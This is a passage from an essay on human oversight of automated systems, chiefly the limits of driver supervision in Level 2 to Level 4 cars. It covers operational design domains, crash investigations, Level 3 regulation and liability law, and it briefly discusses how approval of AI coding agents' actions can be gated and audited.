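Article 14 combines protections that place very different demands on people. A stop button helps only if someone notices a problem while the system is running, so it depends on constant readiness. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Evidence from other industries suggests that this approval step is more likely to work. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest protection. Volvo's test drivers had learned about their car's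 limits, and many still waited for it to brake.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. He also thinks these policies can make matters worse, because a government agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say. The official then takes the blame for errors that they had little chance of catching. Uber's operator was in a similar position, because she was the main safeguard against errors by software that her employer knew was unfinished.

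Green wants institutions to take more responsibility. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it. At present, the people who write the rules usually assume that the overseer will be effective, and nobody tests this.

One reply is that Green's evidence counts mainly against asking people to check everything, and checks can be selective. For example, an agent could work freely on copies of files and need approval only to delete the originals, spend money or send something outside the company. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to a restricted part of the computer had reduced its permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. The same reduction would leave the invented user with 32 requests a day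 instead of 200, which would take about an hour to review at two minutes each. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer examine.

Using a filter to choose which actions a person reviews moves the risk to the filter. If it wrongly labels a dangerous action as routine, no person sees it, which is a new kind of silent failure. Random checks can measure how often this happens but can't prevent much of it. If one unreviewed action in 1,000 is harmful, a person who checks a random 5 per cent will catch at most one harmful action in twenty. But over about 3,000 checks, they have a 95 per cent chance of coming across at least one, so the company would probably learn that its filter was letting harmful actions through.

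An organisation can also test its reviewers by adding fake harmful requests to the queue and counting how many they approve. This would measure the miss rate and make harmful requests less rare, which should help reviewers spot the real ones. Approving a fake request does no damage if the software then blocks it, so a company that relies on human approval has little excuse for not measuring how well it works.

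## Limits on where and when a system may be used

A carmaker can make a Level 2 system work only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the carmaker designed it for. This is like letting a coding agent change only copies of files, so that it does little harm while its user isn't paying attention. The restriction leaves the driver fewer failures to catch, and if it includes a speed cap, the driver also has more time to catch them. But the driver still has to supervise the system within the ODD, and someone or something has to notice when the car has left it.

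### How a car enforces a limit

Road type is the simplest limit to enforce, because the car can find its position by satellite and look up the road on a stored map. The NTSB says Ford does this for BlueCruise, which lets drivers switch on hands-free mode only in "Blue Zones". These are stretches of motorway with detailed maps, lanes of a suitable width and no very tight bends. The car's camera must also detect lane markings on both sides.

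A fixed speed cap needs no map. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving up to 80 mph, and if the driver accelerates past that, the car switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. A cap tied to the local speed limit is harder to enforce because maps go out of date. At the site of the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, the car's map listed a limit of 55 mph, but the posted limit at the roadworks was 45 mph.

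Weather and light are harder still because they change during a trip. The car has to infer from its own sensors that conditions have become unsuitable, for example when glare washes out the camera's image. Its only means of detecting fog may be a camera that the fog impairs.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes "hard" constraints, which the system imposes, from "soft" ones, which are cautions on the screen or in the manual. A soft constraint works only if drivers have read it, remember it, can tell whether the road qualifies and are willing to comply. The ten pages on driver assistance in Tesla's 2016 manual contained 16 warnings and four cautions.

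### Fewer failures and more time

A limit helps most when it excludes the situations that a system handles worst. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes an error every 1,000 miles on motorways and every 50 miles on other roads. An owner who uses it for 8,000 motorway miles and 2,000 other miles can expect 48 errors, 40 of them off the motorway. Confining the system to motorways removes those 40 errors, but the owner must then drive the other 2,000 miles unaided and may make mistakes of their own.

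Speed caps help by giving the driver more time to react. The table uses the same example as before, a driver who recognises a stopped car at 150 metres and can brake at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time left before hard braking must begin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 23 m | 7.1 s |
| 60 mph | 51 m | 3.7 s |
| 70 mph | 70 m | 2.6 s |
| 80 mph | 91 m | 1.6 s |
| 113 mph | 182 m | None |

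The table slightly overstates the time drivers have at low speeds. A stopped car's image grows more slowly when the approaching car is slower, so the driver may recognise it later. If recognition depends only on how fast the image widens, a driver at 40 mph recognises the stopped car at about 113 metres and has 5.1 seconds, still twice as long as at 70 mph.

A speed cap can also keep the car slow enough for safeguards that don't depend on the driver to work. From September 2029, most new cars in the United States must have automatic emergency braking that avoids hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the system must apply the brakes but doesn't have to prevent the collision. A Level 2 system capped at 62 mph would therefore have a backstop if it failed to brake for a stopped vehicle, which is one of its most dangerous failures.

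Limits on road type can conflict with limits on speed. Motorways have no crossing traffic and few pedestrians, but cars travel faster on them than anywhere else. A system used only on motorways will probably fail less often than one used everywhere, but its driver will probably have less time to respond when it does.

### The Williston crash and the NTSB's proposal

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect vehicles crossing the car's path, and neither the car nor its driver braked.

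The Tesla driver had time to react but didn't. The NTSB calculated that he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the lorry, and NHTSA estimated at least seven. The NTSB found that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla driver had relied too heavily on the automation. It also blamed Autopilot's design for letting him disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against.

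The road, US Highway 27A, had two lanes in each direction and a wide median, but side roads met it at ordinary junctions. One passage in Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was only for "highways and limited-access roads", and a driver could easily think that included this one. Another passage specified highways with entry and exit ramps, which would exclude it.

The car already had much of the information it needed to enforce the restriction. Its software classified roads and used the classification to set a maximum speed. Earlier in the trip, on an undivided road with a 60 mph limit, it capped his speed at 65 mph, although the driver had set 70. It classified the road where he died as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph. He could use Autopilot on both roads. If the software had enforced the manual's stricter wording, he would have been steering the car himself and would probably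 have been watching the road.

In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo to limit their Level 2 systems to the conditions those systems were designed for. KQED reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said automakers should be able to do this with GPS mapping. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that automakers had set these limits.

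Five of the six makers replied with the steps they were taking, according to IndustryWeek's *US officials slam Tesla over inaction on safety upgrades*. Tesla made the timing of Autopilot's warnings to hold the wheel depend on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. By October 2021, Tesla had sent NTSB no official response. That month, NTSB's new head wrote to Elon Musk to ask for action, as Krisher (2021) reported in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*.

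NHTSA (2018) replied that it had no plans to develop a verification method and would use its powers over defects if a problem emerged. NTSB raised the subject again after a Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, and NHTSA (2020) explained its refusal more fully. A system's design conditions include speed, road type, weather, light and traffic, and makers can change them with a software update. US law requires safety standards to be objective and practicable, and NHTSA doubted that one test could cover every system. It added that a system restricted to mapped roads might not switch on at a test track. Its main argument was that driver assistance relies on an attentive driver to manage a system's design conditions.

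The practical objections are persuasive against a single test for everything, but weaker against a test of road type alone, because an inspector could drive onto a road outside the declared limit and try to switch the system on. The last reason depends on the driver doing a job that the NTSB had just found a driver had failed to do.

NHTSA has not adopted such a test, and makers still differ widely. In March 2026, the NTSB praised Ford for restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads. It also wanted federal guidelines to cover maximum speeds based on what each system can do.

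### Mapped and unrestricted systems

The contrast between Ford's mapped system and Tesla's approach is less sharp than it first appears, because Ford restricts only the hands-free mode.

| System | Where it works | Highest cruising speed |
|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise, hands-free (2022 car) | Mapped motorways | 80 mph |
| BlueCruise, hands on the wheel (2022 car) | Most roads with suitable lane markings | 113 mph |
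| Autopilot (2016 software) | Most roads with adequate lane markings | 90 mph on "preferred" roads, lower on some others |

BlueCruise can keep steering after the car leaves the mapped network, but the driver must then hold the wheel, which is not required on the network. The NTSB called the 113 mph speed cap "clearly excessive", though it played no part in either BlueCruise crash.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers on city streets as well as motorways. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a Tesla post saying that the system "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". A driver who uses it for a whole trip meets junctions, cyclists and parked cars that a motorway-only system does not have to handle.

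There is little evidence about which approach leads to fewer crashes. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 of the Level 2 crash reports that NHTSA requires, about 85 per cent of the total. But Tesla's cars usually notify the company of a crash automatically, while Ford learned of at most two of its reported incidents that way. The counts also come without the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. NHTSA has now asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for each type of road.

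### The driver still has to supervise inside the limit

Both fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024 happened on motorways where Ford allowed hands-free driving. The geofence worked as Ford intended, but the drivers still failed to respond to stopped cars.

The Philadelphia crash suggests that Ford may have drawn the limit too loosely. The roadworks there had a reduced speed limit and narrowed lanes, but the lanes were still wide enough for hands-free mode to stay available. A rule against hands-free driving in roadworks would have excluded that stretch, provided that the car could recognise the roadworks.

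The San Antonio crash is harder to exclude, because it happened on a straight, lit motorway. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current braking systems to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. A limit based on what the car can detect would therefore rule out fast driving after dark, which would remove much of the reason for buying the system. Level 2 makers can allow use in such conditions because they rely on the driver to handle whatever the car misses.

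Limiting where and when a system can be used may also make drivers less attentive, because the system then makes fewer errors to remind them that it can fail. The NTSB cites research in which drivers disengaged more in situations they considered less risky, and a quiet motorway is likely to seem less risky than a city street.

Laboratory evidence suggests that having fewer errors to catch would usually outweigh this effect. In the earlier example, the limit cut the number of errors a driver faced from 48 to 8. If the driver had been missing the same share of errors everywhere, that share would have to rise more than sixfold before more errors went uncaught. Baggage screeners' miss rate rose by less than that, although their targets became far rarer.

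But drivers may miss a larger share of errors on motorways than on other roads. Suppose they miss 5 per cent of the 8 errors on motorways and 1 per cent of the 40 on other roads, where they expect trouble. That leaves 0.4 uncaught errors on each type of road, or 0.8 in total. Confining the system to motorways halves the total, but if drivers then relax and miss 10 per cent of motorway errors, it returns to 0.8, and all the uncaught errors happen at motorway speed. Whether a limit helps therefore depends on how drivers' attention changes on the roads where the system is still allowed, which makers could measure.

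A maker can also tighten the limit and the monitoring together. Mueller and colleagues recommend that Level 2 systems operate only within their operational design domain (ODD), along with other measures that include driver monitoring. Combining the two is better than a limit alone, but it still depends on effective monitoring.

### Noticing that the car has crossed the limit

A car can warn its driver well before a mapped motorway ends. Fog, glare and dust come with less warning, and the driver may not realise they have impaired the system. For example, a driver can block low sun with a visor, but the same sun may still blind a camera.

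NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's FSD performs in poor visibility since October 2024. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software to detect when they can't see well enough. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. When NHTSA reviewed Tesla's responses, it found more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

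Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The number of crashes may be higher, because limitations in Tesla's data kept it from identifying them consistently. The crashes show one way a driver can lose the system's help without being told, but nine crashes among millions of cars don't establish how often the software fails.

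In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. In July NHTSA wrote to Tesla that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to intervene. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage. It also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

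Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. Digital Trends' October timeline of NHTSA's actions lists no recall or other decision after the March upgrade, so whether FSD has a defect of this kind remains unsettled.

The investigation is in some tension with NHTSA's 2020 position that the driver must manage the conditions in which a Level 2 system operates. NHTSA is now examining whether Tesla's system gives drivers enough information to do that.

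Even a prompt alert may come too late. Suppose a car enters fog at 70 mph and its driver can't see a stopped vehicle until it is 100 metres away. Braking hard to a stop takes 70 metres, which leaves the driver less than a second to react. The driver would have 2.5 seconds if the car had already slowed to about 53 mph. A system that detects fog should therefore slow the car as well as warn the driver.

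### When a limit could replace supervision

Limiting where and when a system may be used removes the need for supervision only if the system can handle everything it may encounter within those limits. On a motorway at night, this includes a stopped car without lights, cargo that has fallen onto the road and a lane closure that isn't on the map. The system must also detect when it is about to leave those limits, for example because of a fog bank ahead, while it can still drive safely. It must then keep driving until the person has taken over, or bring the car to a minimal risk condition if nobody does.

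Narrow limits make all this easier to achieve. At 40 mph in a dry, daytime traffic jam, a car meets fewer kinds of hazard and needs only 23 metres to brake to a stop. But it can still hit an obstacle it fails to detect, and a plan for stopping safely is no use if the software doesn't trigger it. If either failure can happen within the limits, someone still has to watch the road.

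## Moving the monitoring task and the liability to the system

At Levels 3 and 4, the system monitors the road instead of the driver, so a driver who reads a message while it is driving is not neglecting a duty to watch. Other proposals leave monitoring to the driver but make the carmaker liable when that monitoring fails. These are different remedies, though people often treat them as one because "responsibility" can mean either the monitoring task or the liability.

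### Who watches, who pays and who takes the blame

A driver can be responsible for an automated car in three senses. The driver may have the monitoring task, which is to detect and respond to hazards. The driver may have the liability, the legal duty to pay for injuries and damage. Or a criminal court or the public may blame the driver. Lawmakers and companies can move any one of these without moving the others.

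| Arrangement | Monitoring | Liability | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car | Driver | Driver's insurer, and the maker if a court finds the car defective | Usually the driver |
| Uber's test car in Tempe | Operator | Uber, which settled with the victim's family | Operator |
| Level 3 car under the UK's 2024 Act | System, until the time for taking over runs out | Car's insurer, which can claim from the maker | Company, while the system drives |
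| Level 4 robotaxi | System | Usually the company that runs it | Company |

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

When a car takes over the monitoring task, liability does not automatically pass to its manufacturer. In Germany, where both Mercedes-Benz and BMW have sold Level 3 cars, a car's registered keeper is strictly liable to the people it injures, whether a person or the system was driving. The keeper's insurer pays them and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Analysts at S&P Global therefore oversimplify when they write that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above.

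Moving the liability doesn't make anyone more attentive either. If a carmaker promised to pay for every crash that happened with its Level 2 system on, the driver's job would be as dull as before, and the driver would have slightly less to lose by neglecting it. The Volvo employees who watched their car drive into an obstacle were waiting for it to act, so different insurance is unlikely to have made them brake sooner.

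Liability can still prevent crashes by changing what the maker does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drivers of a million Level 2 cars miss errors that cause 200 crashes a year, at an average cost of $500,000. Better driver monitoring that halved those crashes would save $50 million a year, or $50 per car. A maker that paid for every crash would save money by fitting the monitoring if it cost less than $50 per car. A maker that paid a third of the crash costs would save only about $17 per car, and one that paid nothing would gain only in reputation. But this incentive produces safer cars only if a safer design exists. A maker with no good way of keeping drivers attentive would have to restrict the system, make it monitor its own driving or stop selling it.

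### A Level 3 trip under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the technical requirements for Level 3 systems on motorways, which it calls Automated Lane Keeping Systems. The system must manage every situation while it is on, including its own failures. Under UN Regulation 171, the equivalent for Level 2, responsibility "remains with the driver" (EUR-Lex). The first version of Regulation 157, in force from 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 and added rules for lane changes. Each country still has to permit Level 3 driving in its own law, and S&P Global reports that only a few have, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

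A trip goes as follows.

1. **Activation.** The system is off when the car starts, and the driver has to switch it on deliberately. It will start only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, its self-check finds no fault, and the weather and road suit it. The road must ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.
2. **Automated driving.** The person may look away but must stay available. The car checks for signs of this, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not had at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it issues a warning, and if the warning goes unanswered for 15 seconds, it asks the person to take over.
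3. **Takeover request.** If the system knows that its limits are approaching, as at the end of a motorway, it must make the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching them. If something unexpected happens, it makes the request on detecting the problem. The car switches off any film on its built-in screens, and within four seconds it has to strengthen the warning.
4. **Handover.** The system keeps driving in the meantime. It hands over when the person takes hold of the wheel and appears attentive, for example by looking at the road. A person can also override it by steering firmly.
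5. **No response.** At least ten seconds after the request began, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It can begin at once after a severe failure. The system then stays unavailable until someone restarts the car.

The next table shows how much road the car needs if nobody responds and it begins to slow after exactly ten seconds.

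| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Distance while slowing to a stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A camera can't see a stopped lorry 524 metres away round a bend, so the system has to deal with sudden hazards itself. When another vehicle cuts in from the next lane, the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than *v*/12 + 0.35 seconds, provided that the vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Here *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for the system to react. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.2 seconds. Based on the takeover studies, a watchful Level 2 driver needs an estimated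 1.8 seconds on average just to begin responding to an unannounced failure.

### What remains of the driver's job

Critics of Level 3 object that it keeps part of the problem with Level 2, because the driver must still be ready to take over when the system asks. A driver who has been watching a film must do so at short notice, without knowing what the surrounding traffic has been doing.

Most people can act in well under ten seconds, but they may not understand the situation by then. The attention check helps only a little, because a person can hold the wheel and look ahead without noticing a motorcycle in the next lane. People who always use the system on motorways will also get less practice driving there manually.

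Bad takeovers could cause more crashes than ignored takeover requests, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a system asks for help every 1,000 miles and people ignore one request in 100. The car then stops by itself every 100,000 miles. If one stop in 50 leads to a crash, ignored requests cause one crash every 5 million miles. If one in 200 of the people who respond takes over badly enough to crash, bad takeovers cause a crash about every 200,000 miles, or about 25 times as many. Anyone assessing a Level 3 system should therefore look at how well people drive in the half-minute after a takeover, as well as how many respond.

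The stop has its own risks. Under the original rules, the car stopped in its lane, where it became the kind of obstacle that Level 2 cars have hit. The 2023 amendment added provisions for the stop, and a car that can change lanes may be able to reach the hard shoulder.

A silent failure is worse at Level 3 than at Level 2, because the maker has told the only person who might notice it that they needn't watch. People will miss nearly all of these failures, so the system can be as safe as an unaided driver only if the dangerous ones are no more frequent than that driver's crashes. Koopman's objection about burst tyres and smoking engines also applies, since the person may have to notice these without an alert.

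Even so, Level 3 requires much less of people than Level 2 does. They only have to respond to an alarm, and if they don't, the car slows down. Relying on that response would be hardest to justify at high speed on busy roads, where stopping in the lane is dangerous and people have the most to take in before they start driving.

### Level 4 and remote assistance

A Level 4 system that can't continue has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, perhaps by pulling onto the shoulder, leaving at the next exit or, if nothing better is possible, stopping in its lane. European Union approval rules exempt fully automated vehicles from monitoring whether a driver is available. Robotaxis such as Waymo's carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

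The safest place to stop depends on what has just happened, and the system can get this wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision, so it then tried to pull over to reduce risk, but dragged her about six metres and made her injuries worse. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

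Many Level 4 services also employ people who help the cars remotely. SAE distinguishes remote driving, in which a person operates the vehicle, from remote assistance, in which a person supplies information or advice when the vehicle can't manage a situation. In an example of remote assistance, a robotaxi reaches a lane partly closed by cones, slows or stops, then sends camera images and requests help from an assistant, who might confirm that the lane is closed or suggest a way round. The car still detects hazards, steers and brakes for itself, and it can reject a suggested route that it assesses as unsafe.

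Remote assistance resembles approving an AI agent's actions more than supervising a Level 2 car, because the car waits if the assistant is slow to answer. But a stationary car can block a junction or an ambulance, and an assistant who misreads an image can send the car the wrong way. The arrangement also depends on the car detecting when it needs help. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it won't request help from the assistant.

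Requests for remote help can also arrive together. When a power cut switched off traffic lights across parts of San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested confirmation at dark junctions that a backlog built up, and some cars stood still in the road. If 1,000 cars each send one question an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, answering them keeps about eight assistants busy. At 20 questions an hour per car, it takes about 167. A fleet must therefore be able to cope safely with slow answers. Otherwise it still depends on people being ready at every moment, with assistants in an office replacing drivers.

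### Why Mercedes-Benz and BMW stepped back

Mercedes and BMW sold Level 3 systems that worked within narrow limits (Jacobs, S&P Global, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*; BMWBLOG, *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech*, 2026; auto motor und sport, *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*).

| | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
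|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 95 km/h in Germany, 40 mph in the United States | 60 km/h |
| Roads | German motorways, and some highways in California and Nevada | Motorways and other divided roads |
| Main exclusions | In the United States, darkness and poor weather | Roadworks, toll plazas, and rainy or wintry conditions below 3°C |
| Price | In the United States, $2,500 a year on top of the hardware | €5,110 to about €6,000 |
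| Supervised replacement | MB.Drive Assist Pro | Symbiotic Drive, at €1,450 in the iX3 |

In 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class, and BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series. Both companies turned to hands-free systems that work on far more roads but require the driver to watch the road.

BMW said demand was too weak for the system to be profitable. Its development chief, Joachim Post, said the company would return to Level 3 when it had a workable business model. In November, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that BMW was still citing weak demand while continuing development. A Mercedes spokesperson said the company did not want to sell a system with little benefit for customers and expected a more useful one within two or three years. Jacobs adds that Mercedes had ended its contract with Luminar,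 which supplied the system's laser sensors and later went bankrupt. According to S&P Global, Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 because of cost, the difficulty of validating it and limited interest from buyers.

The weak demand is easy to understand. A hypothetical driver who spent ten minutes in suitable slow traffic on 200 days a year would use BMW's system for about 133 hours in four years. At €5,110, each hour of not having to watch the road would cost about €38. A driver with clear motorways or a rainy commute would get fewer hours for the same price.

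Analysts give liability more weight than the makers do. S&P Global says carmakers moved to supervised systems partly because liability stays with the driver, and *auto motor und sport* says the maker's responsibility at Level 3 makes safety checks and documentation more demanding. They may be right, because expected legal costs would make a system less profitable and a carmaker has little reason to mention them in an announcement. But the public statements don't show how much those costs mattered. A system that cost more than three times as much as its replacement and switched off in a cold drizzle could have failed commercially even without legal costs.

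Other carmakers still plan to sell eyes-off systems. Ford intends to offer its first in 2028 (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes*), and General Motors has announced one for the same year. S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better software to make later Level 3 systems more viable.

The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence about whether Level 3 is safe, but they do show a commercial obstacle to moving the monitoring task to the system. Limiting a system to narrow conditions makes it easier for the system to handle everything it meets, but leaves the buyer fewer hours to use it. The maker can sell a less capable system for use on many more roads if a human remains responsible for its mistakes.

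### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system over which they had limited control. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

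Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France 447. In both, she argues, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design that gave them confusing information. The Tempe crash also fits her description. The operator lost her reputation and was convicted of a crime, but no one was convicted for the decisions to switch off Volvo's emergency braking and remove the second operator.

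But a person can be a moral crumple zone and still be at fault. The operator in Tempe had been streaming a video against her employer's rules, and the Air France pilot's inputs put his aircraft into a stall. Elish's idea explains why investigators should look beyond the nearest person, but it doesn't settle how a court should divide the blame. Legislators and legal scholars have proposed rules for that.

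### The UK's protection for the person in the driving seat

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The government's safety principles must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, usually the maker or software developer, must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation.

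The person in the driving seat of such a car is a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, they cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for matters like insurance and children's seat belts. If the car makes a takeover request, this immunity lasts until the time allowed for taking over runs out.

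An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer of a listed self-driving car to pay the victim of a crash the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault, including the maker. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective before being paid. The two Acts treat monitoring, liability and blame separately.

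The immunity can end abruptly. Someone absorbed in a film can become answerable for the car's driving a few seconds after an alarm they barely registered. The 2024 Act reduces this risk by requiring that the request to take over give the person enough time to prepare, and that the car deal safely with someone who does not respond. A larger limitation is that the immunity doesn't cover Level 2 drivers, because a car that needs monitoring can't qualify as self-driving. The Act does help them by making it an offence to market an unauthorised car in terms likely to make people think it can drive itself. A carmaker that advertised "L2.9" driving in Britain would be taking a legal risk once that rule was in force.

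Most of this has yet to happen. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, still refers to the list of self-driving vehicles under the 2018 Act.

### Rules for the "awkward middle"

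William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman examine the cases that the British immunity does not cover. Their article *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) proposes rules that US states could adopt for cars in which a person and a computer share the driving.

Widen and Koopman would treat the software as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver, and would hold the manufacturer liable for its negligence. If the car ran a red light, a victim could sue over the violation, much as they would sue a human driver. Under ordinary product-liability law, a victim usually has to show that the car had a defect, which can require experts to examine the company's secret software.

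They also replace SAE's levels, for legal purposes, with four modes. The human is responsible in conventional driving, and the manufacturer is responsible in autonomous driving and testing. Responsibility is harder to assign in supervisory driving, which includes Level 2, so they want the law to consider whether the human had a realistic chance to prevent the crash. A person who receives a takeover request would have at least ten seconds before liability could shift to them.

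A fixed period is easy for courts to apply and gives manufacturers a clear target, but no single figure suits every case. Ten seconds is more than an alert driver needs on an empty road, but may be too short for someone who has just woken up. If the system fails without asking the driver to take over, the period has no starting point, and a court would still have to decide when a reasonable supervisor should have noticed the failure. Manufacturers could also object that they would be paying for the negligence of drivers they can't control. The evidence on complacency weakens this objection somewhat, because manufacturers decide how the car monitors its driver and how much the driver has to do.

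### *Benavides v. Tesla*

American courts have had to apply existing law to driving automation that still needs a human supervisor. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts of *Benavides v. Tesla*, which arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019.

George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road. The system had limited his speed to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

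McGee could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot disengaged 1.65 seconds before the collision, giving only a visual alert.

The driver acknowledged that he had known it was his job to respond to a stop sign. According to the plaintiffs, he also believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car. Many of Volvo's test drivers also believed both that they were responsible and that the car would probably handle the situation.

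The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features that would have made it reasonably safe. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with other business groups to support Tesla's appeal, disputes the argument for each.

| Missing feature | How it might have helped | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| A limit to suitable roads | McGee could not have used Autopilot there | It was not standard in 2019, and he could still have sped and looked down |
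| A camera that monitors the driver | The car could have warned him as he looked for the phone | It was not standard in 2019 |
| Braking for obstacles outside the lane | The car could have slowed for the SUV | It could brake for false alarms and cause a rear-end crash |

Florida courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. They must judge the product by what was known when the company made it. The business groups are right that few cars had these features in 2019. But General Motors' Super Cruise had combined a driver-facing camera with a limit to mapped motorways since 2017, the year the NTSB asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot. It was therefore known and practical to limit such a system to the kinds of road that Tesla's own manual specified. McGee might still have crashed without Autopilot,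 since other drivers had run the same stop sign unaided.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages against Tesla as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Together, these were Tesla's 33 per cent share of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

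Earlier juries had been more favorable to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on the company. It describes *Benavides* as the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not agreed to any warnings and had nothing to do with the car, so the jury could not reject their claim on the grounds that they should have paid attention.

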